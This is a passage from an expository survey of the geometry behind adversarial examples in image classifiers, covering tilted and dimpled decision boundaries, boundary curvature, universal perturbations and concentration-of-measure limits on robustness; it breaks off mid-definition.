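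At 84 degrees, the point on the tilted boundary nearest to (1, 0) is about (0.99, −0.10). To reach it, the attacker makes a small change to the second coordinate and barely changes the first, which is the only one that distinguishes the categories. The altered point is still 0.99 away from the true boundary.

The tilt causes ordinary errors only if the data vary along the second coordinate. An image in the first category is misclassified when its second coordinate falls below −0.105. If that coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens to about 15% of the images. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the coordinate must fall more than five standard deviations below its mean, which almost never happens, so these errors would not appear in a test set. Tanay and Griffin give a more extreme case in which the variance of the data is a million times smaller along one direction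 than along the other. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees then changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers.

For real images, they compare a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the category whose average is closer. The angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors is the "deviation angle". They also define the strength of a category's adversarial examples by reflecting its average image i across the boundary to a point m(i) and comparing that point with the other category's average, j:

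strength = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ )

The strength is zero if the reflection lands on the other average, and approaches 90 degrees if the reflection stays close to the average it started from. When the boundary passes midway between the averages, the strength equals the deviation angle. This definition doesn't depend on high dimension, and Tanay argues in *Adversarial Examples, Explained* that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples.

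### Why a boundary would tilt

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, so that no classifier could achieve an error rate below 2.5% on new images. With regularisation, which lets a support vector machine tolerate some training errors, the deviation angle was about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the machine separated even the noise images perfectly, and the angle rose to about 87 degrees. The adversarial perturbations for this second machine were barely visible and looked like static, as they do for deep networks.

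The same thing happened with the handwritten 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation in seven steps, the deviation angle rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. The error rate on new digits was lowest in the middle of this range. The first increases in the angle improved accuracy, so some fragility came with a better classifier. The later increases tilted the boundary along directions in which the digits hardly vary, and did not improve accuracy on new images. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a curved version of this useless tilt.

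But their own results show that overfitting is not the only cause. When they rescaled each pixel to have the same variance before training, the error rate on new digits was only 1.2%, yet the deviation angle was about 85 degrees. Rescaling enlarges the patterns that hardly vary, so the classifier can use them without large weights, and regularisation no longer protects against small pixel changes. Deep networks transform their inputs many times, and Goodfellow found that standard forms of regularisation did not make them robust.

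Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million drawings without repeating any, so it had little opportunity to overfit, but it was still fragile. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that prolonged training could improve accuracy on new images while severely damaging robustness. A boundary can evidently tilt along low-variance directions without the poor test results that usually reveal overfitting. Tanay cautions that the boundaries of deep networks are too convoluted to draw in a single plane, so the tilted boundary is only an analogy for them.

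### What linearity gets right near an image

If a network were exactly linear, one step of the fast gradient sign method would be the best possible attack, and repeating it would not help. Salvatore and colleagues point out that iterative attacks work better, which suggests that curvature matters. How much it matters depends on the size of the change to the input.

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far the linear prediction holds in seven trained image networks. They express a perturbation's size in grey levels, where one level means that pixels typically change by one step on the 0–255 scale. Along random directions, the response departed from the prediction by more than 10% at a median size of 0.05 to 0.31 levels, depending on the network. Along the direction in which a network is most sensitive, this happened at even smaller sizes.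 The change to the panda was about one grey level, which is too large for the linear prediction to hold to within 10% for most images.

The gradient still predicts the direction of the change well at somewhat larger sizes. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that also takes one step along the sign of a gradient. At its usual step of 0.357 levels, the score changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but in the median case it changed by only 31 to 64% of the predicted amount. They also tested DeepFool, an attack that computes where the boundary would be if the network were linear, steps just past that point, and repeats. The first step would always change a linear network's label, but on four ImageNet networks it did so for only 8.5 to 39.4% of images.

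An attacker who overestimates the effect of a step can take another, so this error matters less than choosing the wrong direction. This helps explain why gradients predict vulnerability well even though networks aren't linear. On CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty on large gradients and others on adversarial examples from an iterative attack. At a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or just over one grey level, both methods gave the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. At the usual budget of eight grey levels, the gradient at the original image is much less reliable.

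### How the accounts fare against the five facts

A tilted boundary runs close to the whole data manifold, not just to the hard cases, which explains why nearly every image has an adversarial example nearby. The linear argument explains this only if the summed shift is larger than the gap between the categories, and for the black-and-white images it isn't.

The tilted boundary explains why noise is mostly harmless only when combined with the linear argument. In the two-dimensional example with a tilt of 84 degrees, a random step of length 0.2 takes a centre across the boundary about one time in three. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step of the same length typically moves the centre only 0.004 towards the boundary, which is 0.10 away. So a classifier can be fragile even in low dimensions, but random tests miss the fragility only in high dimensions.

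Tilting better explains why perturbations look like noise. Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to have similar values, so the directions of low variance are mostly fine, rapidly alternating patterns. According to the linear argument, the perturbation follows the weights, but the argument doesn't predict what the weights will look like.

The linear explanation accounts for transfer better than the tilted boundary does. Models that learn similar weights should share adversarial directions, but if boundaries tilt to fit accidents of the training data, they should tilt differently in models trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues did find much less transfer between networks trained on different halves of the digits, but 43% is still too much for accidents alone to explain.

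Adversarial training can help under both accounts. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model can't keep its output constant around each training image while still giving different images different labels, but a deep network can. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. In its experiments, the perturbations that fooled adversarially trained networks stayed closer to the data manifold, and closer still when training used a stronger attack. If part of the tilt improves accuracy, removing it would also explain why these networks do worse on unaltered images. Neither account predicts how much robustness adversarial training should achieve or explains why the best CIFAR-10 models still fail on about a quarter of images.

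## How close the boundary lies and what shape it has

Tanay and Griffin analyzed tilted boundaries in linear classifiers, but a deep network's boundary can curve. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a specific curved shape and a reason training would produce it.

### The dimpled manifold model

The training loss depends only on how a network labels images near the data manifold, so the boundary can take any course elsewhere. A simple picture is a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of red and blue points arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. The sheet is the manifold, the points are training images from two categories, and the vertical direction represents all the directions off the manifold. When Shamir and colleagues trained a small network on such data, its boundary ran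 close to the whole sheet, just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls we might expect between the colours.

They explain this shape by two phases of training. Suppose the boundary starts well above some part of the sheet, so the network labels everything there blue. The red points raise the loss, and training pushes the boundary down towards them. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pushes it up towards the blue points. Nearly all of this pressure is towards the sheet, so the boundary soon lies close to it. In a slower second phase, training bends the boundary into shallow dimples that pass each cluster on the correct side. The dimples can stay shallow if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, because a point just above the boundary then gets a confident answer. But a steep score also means that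 a tiny vertical step can reverse the answer.

On this account, perturbations are tiny because the boundary lies just above or below every image. The attack moves at right angles to the manifold, not along it towards other images, so the perturbations don't resemble the target category. In Shamir and colleagues' example, an attacker can make a network classify a cat as guacamole without adding anything green. The perturbation looks like noise because it spreads over thousands of coordinates that have little to do with guacamole. The choice of norm also contributes to this look. A gradient-sign attack changes every pixel by the same amount, including the background, whereas Shamir and colleagues' ℓ2 perturbations were concentrated around the object's outline.

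The model also implies that adversarial training deepens the dimples, because the boundary must also pass beyond the perturbed copies. Shamir and colleagues expect this to require sharper turns, which would make training harder and reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

### Tests of the dimpled manifold model

Plots of the boundary in two and three dimensions show both phases. Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network. The distance fell during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but the distance was already small before training.

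They also tested whether perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold. They estimated the manifold around an image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They measured how much of each perturbation lay along this estimated manifold, and how much further an attack had to go when it was restricted to the manifold.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
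|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of image space | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the estimated manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of the perturbation ÷ length of its part along the manifold | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for random noise | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Distance for attacks along the manifold ÷ distance for unrestricted attacks | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is random noise, because the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the image space. Only on CIFAR-10 were the perturbations closer to perpendicular than noise would be. For the same reason, the longer distances along the manifold are weak evidence. If a network is roughly linear near an image and its gradient points in a random direction, confining an attack to so few dimensions lengthens it by about the ratio of random noise's total length to the length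 of its component along the manifold. The estimate of the manifold was also rough. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images differed from the originals by an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88, while unrestricted attacks needed only 0.3.

The appearance of the perturbations is more informative. The small part along the manifold was often a meaningful change, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2, or turning the grass around a plane blue so that the plane looked like a ship at sea. The much larger part off the manifold was hard to interpret.

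The cube has only one vertical direction, but the estimated CIFAR-10 manifold has 2,944 dimensions at right angles to it, and the model doesn't predict which of them are dangerous. Shamir and colleagues leave the transfer of adversarial examples between networks as an open problem. They suggest that training on random noise should deepen the dimples much as adversarial training does, but noise training hardly helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) instead links fragility to categories that are hard to separate along the manifold itself.

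### Perturbations on and off the manifold

An estimated manifold may be inaccurate, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold is known. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, slanted, scaled and rotated them. The researchers attacked the pixels with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, then searched for the closest image to each altered one that the program could draw with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original drawing, so the attack had moved the image almost perpendicular to the manifold, much as random noise would.

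Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. For the letters, they altered the latent code instead of the pixels, as Kindermans and Staats later did with drawings of curves. For handwritten characters and pictures of clothes, they trained a separate image generator for each category to keep the true label from changing. These attacks were much harder to carry out but succeeded. They made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

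The researchers then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, the networks made fewer ordinary errors and attacks along the manifold succeeded less often, but ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the manifold are test errors that a search can find, and that robustness off the manifold is largely independent of accuracy. This agrees with what Kindermans and Staats found for their curves.

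It also suggests why adversarial training lowers accuracy. The network has to learn to handle noise-like patterns as well as its actual task, which takes more data. On the letters, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the accuracy of ordinary training. Training on examples from the manifold improved accuracy, especially when there were few images. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* between off-manifold examples, which improve robustness, and on-manifold examples, which improve performance on new data.

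### Fifty directions to the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary without estimating a manifold. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each category, and searched for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changed a network's answer. They then repeated the search, requiring each new perturbation to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions for every image.

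The search could not find so many directions if the boundaries were flat. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so any direction at right angles to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. In a linear classifier with ten categories, at most nine boundaries surround an image, so the search would find at most nine directions.

In an ordinary ResNet-50, the boundary was less than 0.25 away along the nearest direction for 98 of the 100 images, and along the tenth direction for 89. For every image, it was within the usual budget of 0.5 along each of the first ten directions. The distance to the boundary grew fastest over the first few directions and slowly after that. People could only notice the perturbations somewhere beyond the 50th direction.

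Paiton and colleagues also measured how far away the boundary lies between these directions, using 100 random mixtures of them for each image and number of dimensions. The distances increased smoothly as they added dimensions, although in a few cases the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either of them. They had to leave out mixtures that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values, which removed up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network. The boundary may therefore be somewhat further away between the directions than they reported, but the distances along the directions themselves aren't affected.

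Adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 moved the boundary much further from the images. It lay within 0.5 of only 28 images along the nearest direction and 4 along the tenth. Within a distance of 2, the counts were 97 and 81, so the boundary still surrounded most images in many directions. A larger network gave similar results, and the training method mattered much more than the network's design or accuracy. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits, probably because most of their pixels are already close to pure black or white and can't change much.

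### How the boundary curves

A cut through a curved surface traces a curve. The curvature at a point on that curve is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve there, so a straight cut has zero curvature. Cuts through the same point in different directions can have different curvatures. On a two-dimensional surface, the largest and smallest occur at right angles to each other and are called the principal curvatures. A saddle has one positive and one negative. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 dimensions, so it has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. By convention, a curvature is positive if the boundary bends around the image like the inside of a bowl, and negative if it bends away.

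Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from the boundary, and the boundary curves around it with a radius of 10. A path from the image that starts parallel to the nearest part of the boundary crosses it after a distance of √19, or about 4.4. If the boundary were flat, the path would never cross it. Even gentle positive curvature can therefore bring the boundary close to the image in directions that would otherwise be safe.

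Paiton and colleagues calculated principal curvatures for 50 of their images, along ten directions for each image. Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary curved more at the points that attacks reached than at points between two test images. It also curved much more along the attack directions than along random ones. In ordinary networks, the average curvature near images tended to be negative.

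Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant. The greater distance fits the deeper dimples that Shamir and colleagues expected, but the flattening counts against the sharper turns they also expected. Sharper turns could still exist on the slopes between dimples, where nobody has measured, but the boundary between pairs of test images also became flatter. The result also fits poorly with a simple reading of the linear explanation, because the more robust network has the flatter boundary.

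### One perturbation for most images

The boundaries around different images are also similar in some ways. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would change a network's answer for most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the answer for an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that pushes that image across the boundary, then shrinks the total if it exceeds the size limit.

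These universal perturbations altered each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, yet they changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on 78 to 94% of new images. A universal perturbation fooled one network on 85% of images, while random noise of the same ℓ2 length fooled it on only 10%. The perturbations also fooled networks they were not computed for, on 39 to 74% of images. This would not happen if the directions in which small changes fool a network were unrelated from image to image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest perturbations for many images and found that most of them lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace fooled the network on 38% of new images.

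That is well above noise but far below 85%, so shared perpendicular directions explain only part of the effect. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) found that curvature explains more. They proved that small universal perturbations must exist if the boundaries around most images curve positively along the same directions. To test this on a CIFAR-10 network, they computed the directions of greatest average positive curvature around 100 training images. Random mixtures of a few such directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length random noise needs. Most of the principal curvatures were close to zero, so these directions are rare.

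Different networks share some of these directions, which helps explain why perturbations transfer between them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simple defence, which was to continue training a network on images with ten universal perturbations. The success rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but repeating the procedure brought no further improvement, because blocking a few perturbations leaves many other mixtures of the same directions available.

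Paiton and colleagues dispute the curvature formulas in this line of work. They tested a version from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal one divided by the radius. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, the correct value is 0.1, but the formula was off by about 150,000 on average. They accept that earlier studies may have got correct values in their own settings. Their result casts doubt on the exact curvature values but not on the success rates, which the researchers measured by running the network on altered images. The negative average curvature near images is also compatible with the shared directions of positive curvature, since a few large positive values can coexist with thousands of small negative ones.

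### Broad regions instead of isolated pockets

These results make the pocket hypothesis of Szegedy and colleagues very unlikely. If wrong answers were confined to isolated pockets, the distance to the boundary should vary sharply with direction, and one perturbation should not work for most images. Paiton and colleagues also reject the idea that the boundary comes close to images only in sharp spikes, since it stays close across dozens of dimensions. They did not measure how far the wrong answers extend beyond the boundary, but Goodfellow and colleagues had already found unbroken stretches of wrong answers along adversarial directions.

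Random noise can still miss such large regions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and a random step typically has only about 13% of its length in any given 50 of them. Noise therefore has to be about eight times as long as a perturbation confined to those 50 dimensions to move the image equally far within them.

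## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

In 2018, several groups used geometry to argue that, when inputs have enough dimensions, any classifier that makes some mistakes has a mistake close to almost every input. If this held for photographs, even a slight mismatch between the learned and true boundaries would explain adversarial examples, and no defence could succeed without removing nearly all ordinary errors.

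### Small regions close to almost everything

The argument relies on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, any region that contains a reasonable share of the points is close to nearly all the other points.

The surface of a ball of radius 1 is a simple example. Suppose a cap around its north pole contains 1% of the surface. The cap's edge is 0.98 above the equator in three dimensions, but only about 0.10 above it in 500 dimensions. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.045. Height is one of these coordinates, so almost all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator, and the cap must extend almost to the equator to contain 1% of the surface. A step of 0.21 is enough to reach the cap from 99% of the surface, which is short compared with the typical distance of about 1.41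 between two random points.

Mathematicians have proved that no region of a sphere's surface is farther, on average, from the remaining points than a cap of the same area. Gathering a classifier's errors in one place therefore can't keep them away from most inputs.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*, introduces a task to which this geometry applies exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

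They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, putting the point back on its own sphere after each step so that it stayed on the data manifold and kept its true label. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

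They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for this task. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard bell curve lies. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making a classifier 100,000 times more accurate therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance.

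Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets of various sizes. Wherever the error rate was large enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that error rate allowed. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters came about as close to this limit as a much simpler one. The error rates of these networks are therefore enough to explain why the nearest errors were so close.

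Whether there are any errors is a separate matter, as the simplest of the three designs showed. This network squares its inputs, and its boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z values are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although most of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. For a random point, coefficients that are too large and too small average out. An attacker can shift the point's length onto coordinates whose coefficients are all wrong in the same direction.

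When the researchers trained this network on 50 million points instead, every coefficient ended up in the correct range, and the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for the same task, based on distances between points. In high dimension, any remaining errors are close to correctly classified points, but a classifier can still have no errors at all.

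### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Noisy copies of a photograph have a simple geometry, even though photographs themselves don't lie on a sphere. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d from the photograph. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The network misclassifies a noisy copy when this part is larger than d. If Φ(t) is the share of the standard bell curve below t, the error rate in noise is

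μ = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. This formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, n, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows with it. In three dimensions the noise has a length of about 0.17, less than the distance to the error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, its length is 5.54, or 24 times that distance. A network can therefore classify 99% of noisy copies correctly and still have an error much closer to the original than those copies are.

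To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each photograph's error rate reached 1%, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to the error was close to the flat-boundary prediction on most photographs. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. Another attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri" at only 0.024, so the prediction for one wrong label can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

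For curved boundaries, closeness to an error has been proved only for the noisy copies. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of them, at least half lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The clean photograph could be much further away. Suppose the network is wrong only on inputs more than 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 photograph. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies lie beyond that distance, and a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, but the photograph is 5.71 away. The link between noise and adversarial examples of clean photographs therefore rests on Ford and colleagues' measurements, not on a theorem.

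Their training experiments support the link. Adversarial training helped a CIFAR-10 network tolerate more noise. Training on noise with σ up to 0.4 moderately improved robustness to attacks, a better result than in Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiments with digits. But noise training doesn't remove the errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Mądry and colleagues' digit network is an exception to the link, because it became more robust to small attacks without handling noise any better.

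### Theorems about every classifier

Other researchers looked for limits that hold for whole families of data. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, gave the most general version. Let c(α, ε) be the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of a region containing a share α of all inputs. For any classifier,

Risk(ε) ≥ c(Risk(0), ε)

where Risk(ε) is again the probability that a random input lies within ε of the error region, and Risk(0) is the ordinary error rate. This follows directly from the definition of c, so everything depends on how large c is. In a concentrated space, a short step outward from a region with 1% of the inputs takes in half the space, and another short step takes in nearly all of it. This happens with random points on a sphere or in a cube, and with strings of independent random entries, where an attacker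 needs to change only about √n of the n entries. Pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so the theorem doesn't tell us whether photographs behave in this way.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow categories of almost any shape, as long as their images are not packed too tightly. In their version for pixel values between 0 and 1, U is the highest density that a category reaches, compared with a uniform spread over all possible images. If the classifier assigns the category to no more than half of image space, then a random image from it is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε with a probability of at least

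1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For any one category, the proof starts from the part of the cube that the classifier assigns to the other categories. This part makes up at least half of the cube, so all but a tiny volume of the cube lies within ε of it. Only images in that tiny volume are safe, and the category can't have many images there unless its density is enormous.

For a category spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and more than 99.9% of its images are within a distance of 1 of an image that gets a different label. But if a category's pixel values cover only half of the possible range, U is 2³⁰⁷² for images the size of CIFAR-10's. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by a third of its full range. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, the formula guarantees nothing even when U is 1.

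Shafahi and colleagues argue that high dimension itself isn't the cause. They proved that enlarging images of digits by copying pixels doesn't change the best achievable robustness per pixel. Ordinary networks did become more fragile on the enlarged digits, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but this is a weakness of training. Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, with digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136. The CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They suspect that CIFAR-10 images are more varied and spread out, which lowers the limit on any classifier's robustness.

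Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image. The generator must be smooth: moving the list by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If no category has more than half of the images, then a change of length η or less is enough to alter the label of at least this share of them:

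1 − 1.25 · exp(−η²/2L²)

At η = 2L, the share is 83%. A suitably scaled image typically has length √d, so this change is relatively small if d is large and L is not.

To apply the theorem to CIFAR-10, they trained a generator with d = 100. For this generator, the theorem implies that changing an image by 10% of its length is enough to alter any classifier's answer on a quarter of the images. In practice, 0.02% was enough for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier 500 times as robust as the ordinary network. They also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many adversarial perturbations. The proof guarantees this only for changes about as large as the general limit, so it can't explain why much smaller ones transfer.

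In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, unrestricted attacks, which can leave the manifold of generated images, needed changes about 30 times smaller than attacks that had to stay on it. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this ratio never has to be more than two. Any classifier can be modified to replace each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it. The modified classifier gives the same answers on generated images, and the smallest change that fools it is at least half as large as the smallest change that fools the original while staying on the manifold. So even under their assumptions, most of the fragility off the manifold is avoidable in principle.

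Neither Shafahi and colleagues nor Fawzi and colleagues consider whether the correct label changes along with the classifier's answer. Their theorems are therefore less relevant to imperceptible changes, which by assumption do not change the correct label.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies this kind of geometry to convolutional networks with random weights. A result about random weights doesn't show that every trained classifier must be fragile.

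### How concentrated real images are

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes other researchers' attempts to measure how concentrated real datasets are. The researchers look for a region that contains a given share of the images but has few other images within the perturbation budget of it. If such a region exists, a classifier could in principle make all its errors there and leave nearly all other images safe.

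Gilmer and colleagues drew a flat boundary across the direction in which handwritten digits vary most, so that 1% of the digits lay beyond it. The average digit was 6.59 away from this region in the ℓ2 norm. For an ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, the errors were only 1.3 away on average. A flat boundary across a direction in which digits hardly vary was 0.084 away, although only 0.01% of the digits lay beyond it. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries run close to the data for the same reason. The distance to the errors therefore depends heavily on their direction, unlike on a sphere, where points vary equally in all directions.

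Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such regions in several datasets. For CIFAR-10, they grouped similar images into boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They looked for a region about as large as the ordinary error rate of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which was 12.7%. The region they found contained 14.2% of the images, and 29.2% were in it or within the usual budget of 8/255 from it. The network's error rate under attack was about 53%. For digits, with a budget of 0.3, 8.3% of the images were in or within reach of the region and the network's error rate under attack was 10.7%, which suggested that the digit network was already close to the limit.

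This search could only overestimate the limit that concentration imposes, since a better region might exist. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) found much better regions by using flat boundaries across directions in which the images vary a lot. In a first test on artificial data, where the correct answer was 84.13%, the new method estimated 84.18%, while the earlier method found no region that gave a figure below 100%.

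For CIFAR-10, the new method found a region containing 5.2% of the images that grew to only 6.3% at a budget of 8/255, and another that grew to 7.3% at 16/255. For digits, a region containing 1.25% of the images grew to 1.75% at a budget of 0.3, so even the digit network was further from the limit than it had seemed. Concentration therefore makes at most about one extra percentage point of error unavoidable on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, but the best models still misclassify about a quarter of attacked images.

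These figures show that a suitable error region exists, but not that training can produce a classifier whose errors lie there. To build one directly, we would have to know the correct label of every image outside the region, including altered images. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether a network could learn such a classifier. If it can't, the obstacle is the difficulty of learning rather than the geometry of the data.

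### Data that permit a robust classifier

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the images in at least one category lie within a very small volume. They call such data "concentrated". This property helps robustness, unlike concentration of measure, which limits it.

The proof uses the fact that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, reducing a ball's radius by 1% removes all but about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. If a classifier resists changes of length ε, the images it gets right must lie at least ε inside the region it assigns to their category. What remains of the region after we remove this outer layer has a volume of at most about

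C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the whole region. Almost all the robustly classified images have to fit into this remnant.

A small volume doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two categories could occupy the same one. Pal and colleagues therefore also proved that a robust classifier exists if each category occupies its own small region and the regions are at least 2ε apart. The classifier assigns a category's label to everything within ε of that category's region. The categories may also overlap slightly, but the classifier will then make some errors.

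In one of their examples, the first category lies within 0.1 of a fixed point on a sphere and becomes ever denser towards that point, while the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the two robustly in any number of dimensions. This doesn't contradict Shafahi and colleagues, because their result guarantees nothing when the density has no upper limit.

The theorems therefore prove that if images are spread widely enough, any remaining errors lie close to almost every image. The geometry does not require errors to remain, and estimates for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits indicate that these images are not spread widely enough for the result to matter much at the usual limits on perturbation size.

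Human vision is further evidence that adversarial examples aren't inevitable. A limit that applies to every classifier applies to people too, and people also misclassify some photographs. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if images came from a smooth generator with a very large d, small changes would fool people in any classification task. They conclude that if human vision is robust, such a generator can't describe natural images. Pal and colleagues likewise infer from human robustness that natural images occupy a small volume. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to search for the worst change, so the evidence is strong only for changes too small for a person to notice.

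## Predictive patterns that people do not use

If geometry doesn't force a classifier's errors to lie close to most images, the data or the training must put them there. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the data are a large part of the cause. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the category but go unnoticed by people. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails, and an attacker can reverse the faint patterns with tiny changes.

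### Useful and robustly useful features

Suppose there are two categories, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. The number then tends to be positive in one category and negative in the other. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

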